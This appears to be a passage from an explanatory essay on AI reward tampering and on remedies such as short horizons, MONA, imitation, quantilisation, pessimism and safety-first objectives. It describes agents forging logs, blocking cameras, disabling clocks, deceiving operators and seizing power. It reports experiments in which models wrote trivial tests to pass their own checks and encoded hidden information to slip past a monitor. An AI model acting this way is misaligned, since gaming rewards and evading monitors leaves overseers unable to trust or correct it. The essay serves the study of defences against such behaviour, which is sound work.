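Demski's case of a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples shows why more examples of the same kind can't rule out $R_L$. If the system judges camera images, it could meet its goal by playing a video of a bridge. A system that judges its own model of the physical world would reject the video, because that model contains no bridge. But it could still learn that "building a bridge" means being one of the recorded situations that people labelled as bridge-building. This hypothesis fits the training examples at least as well as the intended one, and better if people mislabelled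 some of them. No counterexample can refute it, because people would have to label the same example both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

Demski suggests separating the two hypotheses by asking people about hypothetical worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The household assistant could ask whether a cup of coffee would still be worth having in a kitchen with no camera and no log. The coffee is worth 2 under $R_C$ and nothing under $R_L$, so a sincere "yes" would be strong evidence against $R_L$.

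The assistant would have to judge each hypothesis on the imagined kitchen alone. If it could consider the real conversation too, the hypothesis that "good means whatever the person approves of when asked" would fit the answer just as well. For anything more complicated than a cup of coffee, the assistant would also have to explain its model of the world in terms the person could understand, and Demski offers no method for that.

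## Remedies that limit what the assistant optimises

Even if designers can't be sure whether the household assistant's goal is the coffee or the log entry, they can limit how far it pursues whichever goal it has. Cohen and colleagues (2022) discuss several ways to do this, including short horizons, imitation and risk aversion, along with their biggest concerns about these methods. Their argument that a capable agent would take control of the evidence it learns from depends on several premises, so a remedy only has to make one of them false. All of the remedies make the assistant less useful in some way.

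### Caring only about the near future

An agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to start a project that would benefit it next year. In the example of the box and the camera, testing the proximal hypothesis lost the agent 5 units of reward, and it needed 5,000 steps to make up the loss. At one step per second, an hour has only 3,600 steps, so the agent would not run the test. A short horizon therefore breaks the premise that experiments lose little compared with what the agent stands to gain. It probably also breaks the premise that the agent could gain enough power to protect its reward, because an hour is too little time to do so.

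This doesn't prevent quick tampering. A test that lost only 0.05 made up for that loss after 50 steps, and the household assistant can forge a log entry in one step. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen adds that the agent might break the clock that is supposed to end the hour. Designers should therefore ask how long it would take to disable the clock, which could be much less time than seizing power would take.

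Cohen's own design seals the operator in a room with the agent, whereas in the older thought experiment of an AI in a box, the person who talks to it stands outside and can act on its behalf. The operator asks questions, reads the agent's answers on a screen and gives the rewards. The episode ends before the door opens, or earlier if anything suggests that information might leak out. The agent can learn from all its past episodes but optimises only the rewards in the present one, so nothing it could bring about outside the room would increase those rewards. The design therefore violates the premise that the agent has some way of gaining power.

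The agent could still trick the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen considers that bad but not a disaster, because the harm would be confined to "the brain of the operator" and the developers could adjust the system and try again. The main drawback is that the agent can help only through what one person can understand and carry out of the room. That might suit a scientific adviser, but it would be a poor fit for an assistant that has to do physical tasks such as making breakfast.

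### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep more of the usefulness. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high rewards follow at any later point in the episode. MONA strengthens it only according to

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer looks ahead so that the agent doesn't have to. Information that would pay off only in later steps is worth nothing to such an agent, so it has no reason to run a slow test of where its reward comes from. Farquhar and colleagues prove, using a causal diagram, that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does keep an incentive to influence the approval it is about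 to receive, for example by making a bad plan look good.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests it had never seen.

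In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the correct answer, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the rewritten applications. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

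The third setting, Camera Dropbox, resembles Cohen's example more closely. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box fall. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

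The approval in that experiment came from a formula based on perfect behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced it with two programs that had learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames this on short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely finishes anything has little chance to cheat.

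The overseer also has to judge whether an action looks useful in advance, without checking how it turned out. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The cheating came back, because the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy's decision. This requirement prevents the agent from learning good plans that nobody would have predicted, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top players at first took for a blunder.

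MONA would remove the household assistant's reason to hide the coffee today so that the log shows tea next week. It would not stop the assistant from forging a log entry today if the overseer failed to object. It also does not completely rule out longer schemes, because an agent may take the first step of one for some other reason.

### Copying people

An imitator predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. It has no goal to work out from evidence, so it gains nothing by testing hypotheses about the goal or by taking control of a signal. The premise that the system plans its actions to achieve something therefore doesn't hold for an imitator.

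An imitator also copies people's mistakes. The person in the household example gets 2 from coffee and 1 from tea but makes coffee on only 73% of mornings. An assistant that served drinks in the same proportions would average 1.73, whereas always serving coffee would give 2. If the software recorded 60% of the coffees as tea, the imitator would serve tea on about 71% of mornings. Imitation gives the assistant no incentive to corrupt the log, but a corrupt log would harm its performance as much as any other learner's.

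Cohen would be happiest if everyone simply used imitation, and thinks a very capable imitator would be safe. No human has ever taken over the world, Cohen argues, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. Cohen acknowledges that some people in AI safety disagree, but has not found their arguments convincing.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's concern that, even with short-sighted training, a system can learn to plan internally although its training objective does not look ahead. This could also apply to imitation, since predicting a skilled planner may require some planning. Cohen's argument shows that a takeover would be a mistake, but not that training would remove the tendency to make it. Training corrects mistakes in situations that resemble the data, and a takeover would presumably happen in one that doesn't.

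### Choosing at random among the better options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a compromise between copying people and maximising reward. It ranks the actions that a base policy, such as an imitator, might take by their expected reward, then picks at random from the top share $q$, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. This is plain imitation when $q = 1$ and approaches maximisation as $q$ shrinks. Because the choice is random, the premise that the agent always takes the plan with the highest expected reward no longer holds.

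The protection comes from the fact that no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \leq \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If the base policy would tamper with the log on one morning in a million, sampling from the top 10% of its actions leads to tampering on at most one morning in 100,000. This limit holds even if the learned reward ranks tampering above every other action, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

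Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to states in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards. Suppose that at most $k$ of $n$ states are corrupt, that good states are common enough, and that the agent can stay in any state it likes. If it picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least $1 - \sqrt{k/n}$, its average regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{k/n}\right)^2$$

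If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06, whereas maximising the observed reward in the same worlds can lead to a regret close to 1.

In the house with 1,000 states, where the tampered state looked best but was worth 0, the results would be as follows:

| The assistant picks at random from | Chance of the tampered state | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 states | 0.1% | 0.50 |
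| the top 100 | 1% | 0.94 |
| the top 32 | 3% | 0.95 |
| the top 10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| the top 1 | 100% | 0 |

The threshold in the theorem would leave roughly the top 32.

Everitt and colleagues also tried a quantiliser on their grid with one corrupt tile, where an ordinary learner had earned a true reward of about 0.01. With four good tiles, the quantiliser's true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, below the 0.45 expected from choosing evenly between the good tile and the corrupt one. Results varied widely from run to run.

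In most real tasks, an agent can't settle in one good state, so it would have to choose among plans instead. That is riskier if many plans exploit the same fault. The household assistant could forge an entry by editing the file, holding a picture up to the camera or replacing the software, and a random choice among high-scoring plans might pick one of these. The general version requires the plans to draw their reward from different states, but its guarantee can be much weaker, and Everitt and colleagues, who proposed it, consider it unsuitable for practical use.

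### What an imperfect imitator lets through

A base policy that copies people avoids much of this difficulty, because people hardly ever forge log entries. Cohen thinks that with an exact copy of human behaviour, even choosing from the best trillionth of that behaviour would be unlikely to end in a takeover. But a real imitator is never exact, because in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor has to give some probability to actions it can't rule out, including some that no human would take.

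Suppose that it gives one such action a probability $p$ of one in a million, and that this action promises more reward than any other. The quantiliser takes it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the assistant takes the harmful action with probability 0.001. If $q$ is one in a million, the probability is 1. It is still 1 at one in a trillion, because the top share is then a million times smaller than the probability the imitator gave to the harmful action, so it contains nothing else. The limit on expected harm still holds, but it is a million times the harm the action would cause, so it gives no protection.

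Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a related result about a common way of training language models. Developers train the model to earn reward but penalise it for departing from a base model that only predicts text. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

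where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ is the base. A policy that always takes an action to which the base gives one chance in a million has a divergence of $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8. Paid once, that can be a small price for maximum reward ever after.

The proof uses the same kind of ambiguity as the proximal hypothesis. For any account of how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave exactly that way until some unprecedented event, and maximise reward from then on. Both accounts fit everything the imitator has seen equally well. If the addition takes 20 bits to write down, an imitator that halves the prior for every extra bit will give the longer account about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. The agent then only has to wait for the event. More training data helps little, because it rules out only events that have already occurred, and simple new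 ones keep happening.

The result concerns an ideal imitator, but Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with Mixtral 8x7B as its base. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this. They described the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full failure.

A better base policy would give probability only to actions that it was confident a person might take, and use the remaining probability to ask for a demonstration. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a formal theory of an imitator that keeps unlikely events unlikely. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that such a base policy would avoid the problem in theory, but would have to interrupt people for help. Nobody can run the ideal version, and how well an approximation would work is still unknown.

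### Expecting the worst

Another of Cohen's designs keeps a set of world models that fit the past reasonably well and judges each plan by the model in which it goes worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of plausible models and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a mentor, such as a human, to act in its place. It learns from the results which actions are safe, and in time it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

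Pessimism breaks the premise that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information. In the box example, covering the camera gained 5 on average over 10,000 steps. Under the distal hypothesis it lost 5, so a pessimist that considers this hypothesis plausible will not run the test. The disadvantage is that some plausible model will predict disaster for almost anything new. Cohen still expects such an agent to outperform people eventually, because it can draw many confident conclusions from watching a mentor. He also praises RAMBO, a practical system by Marc Rigter and colleagues in which one neural network looks for the best plan while another looks for the worst environment that still fits the data.

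For the household assistant the doubt is about the goal, so it would have to be pessimistic about reward functions as well. Take $R_C$, which values coffee at 2, and $R_L$, which values each "made coffee" entry at 2:

| Action | Worth under $R_C$ | Worth under $R_L$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee off camera | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forge 1,000 entries | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Help the person make coffee on camera | 2 | 2 | 2 |
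| Serve coffee and forge 1,000 entries | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Forged entries made up most of the average of the two functions, but a pessimistic assistant gains nothing by adding them once it has actually made a coffee on camera. If forging makes the person even slightly worse off, the pessimistic assistant will prefer to make the coffee without forging entries.

A weakness of pessimism is that it depends on where each reward function has its zero. Subtracting 5,000 from every value under $R_L$ would not change the behaviour it predicts, so the designer couldn't detect the difference from any log. But $R_L$ would then be the worst case for every action, and the assistant would forge as many entries as it could. The designer could set the value of doing nothing to 0 under both functions, but behaviour can't confirm that assumption either. The designer also has to decide how unlikely a reward function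 must be before the assistant ignores it, since a barely plausible function counts as much as the most probable one. Asking the mentor may not help either, because if the mentor makes coffee in front of the camera, both functions explain it.

### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 paper by Aran Nayebi, ranks four objectives above the assistant's task, in this order: waiting for approval before acting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, and avoiding irreversible changes. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives and the task, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure on any of the four. This breaks the premise that the agent will do whatever earns the most task reward, but the assistant has to ask before doing anything.

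If task rewards lie between −1 and 1, the weights could be 12, 8, 6, 4 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which loses 24. Better scores for truth, impact and the task could make up at most $12 + 4 + 2 = 18$ of this, which leaves a margin of 6. The margin against lying is also 6. Against an irreversible step with the maximum penalty, it is 2. Nayebi proves that in a single round of an adapted off-switch game, the probability of any such failure is at most

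$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

where the $\Delta$s are the three margins, $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned total score. If both errors are 0.01, the probability is at most about 4%.

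The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. Although the average error was tiny in the house with 1,000 states, the largest was 10, so the formula gives a number far above 1, which rules nothing out. Nayebi also promises that the person will benefit overall, but only if they always switch the assistant off when they should expect its plan to do worse than shutdown.

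The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker, at least in the version from July 2025. It requires every margin to be larger than $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B$ is the largest total score possible in one round. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of $B$, so $\gamma$ has to be below $1/9$. A reward two rounds away then counts less than $1/81$ as much as an immediate one, which makes the assistant almost as short-sighted as one trained with MONA. The upper bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so over five rounds it is more than 7,000 times the bound for one. As written, the condition for overall benefit allows no error at all.

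Like the original assistance game, the theorem takes the person's reply as given. In a real house, software would have to recognise the reply and record it. An assistant that had learned to treat the record as the approval could wait as required, then write "approved" in the record and go ahead.
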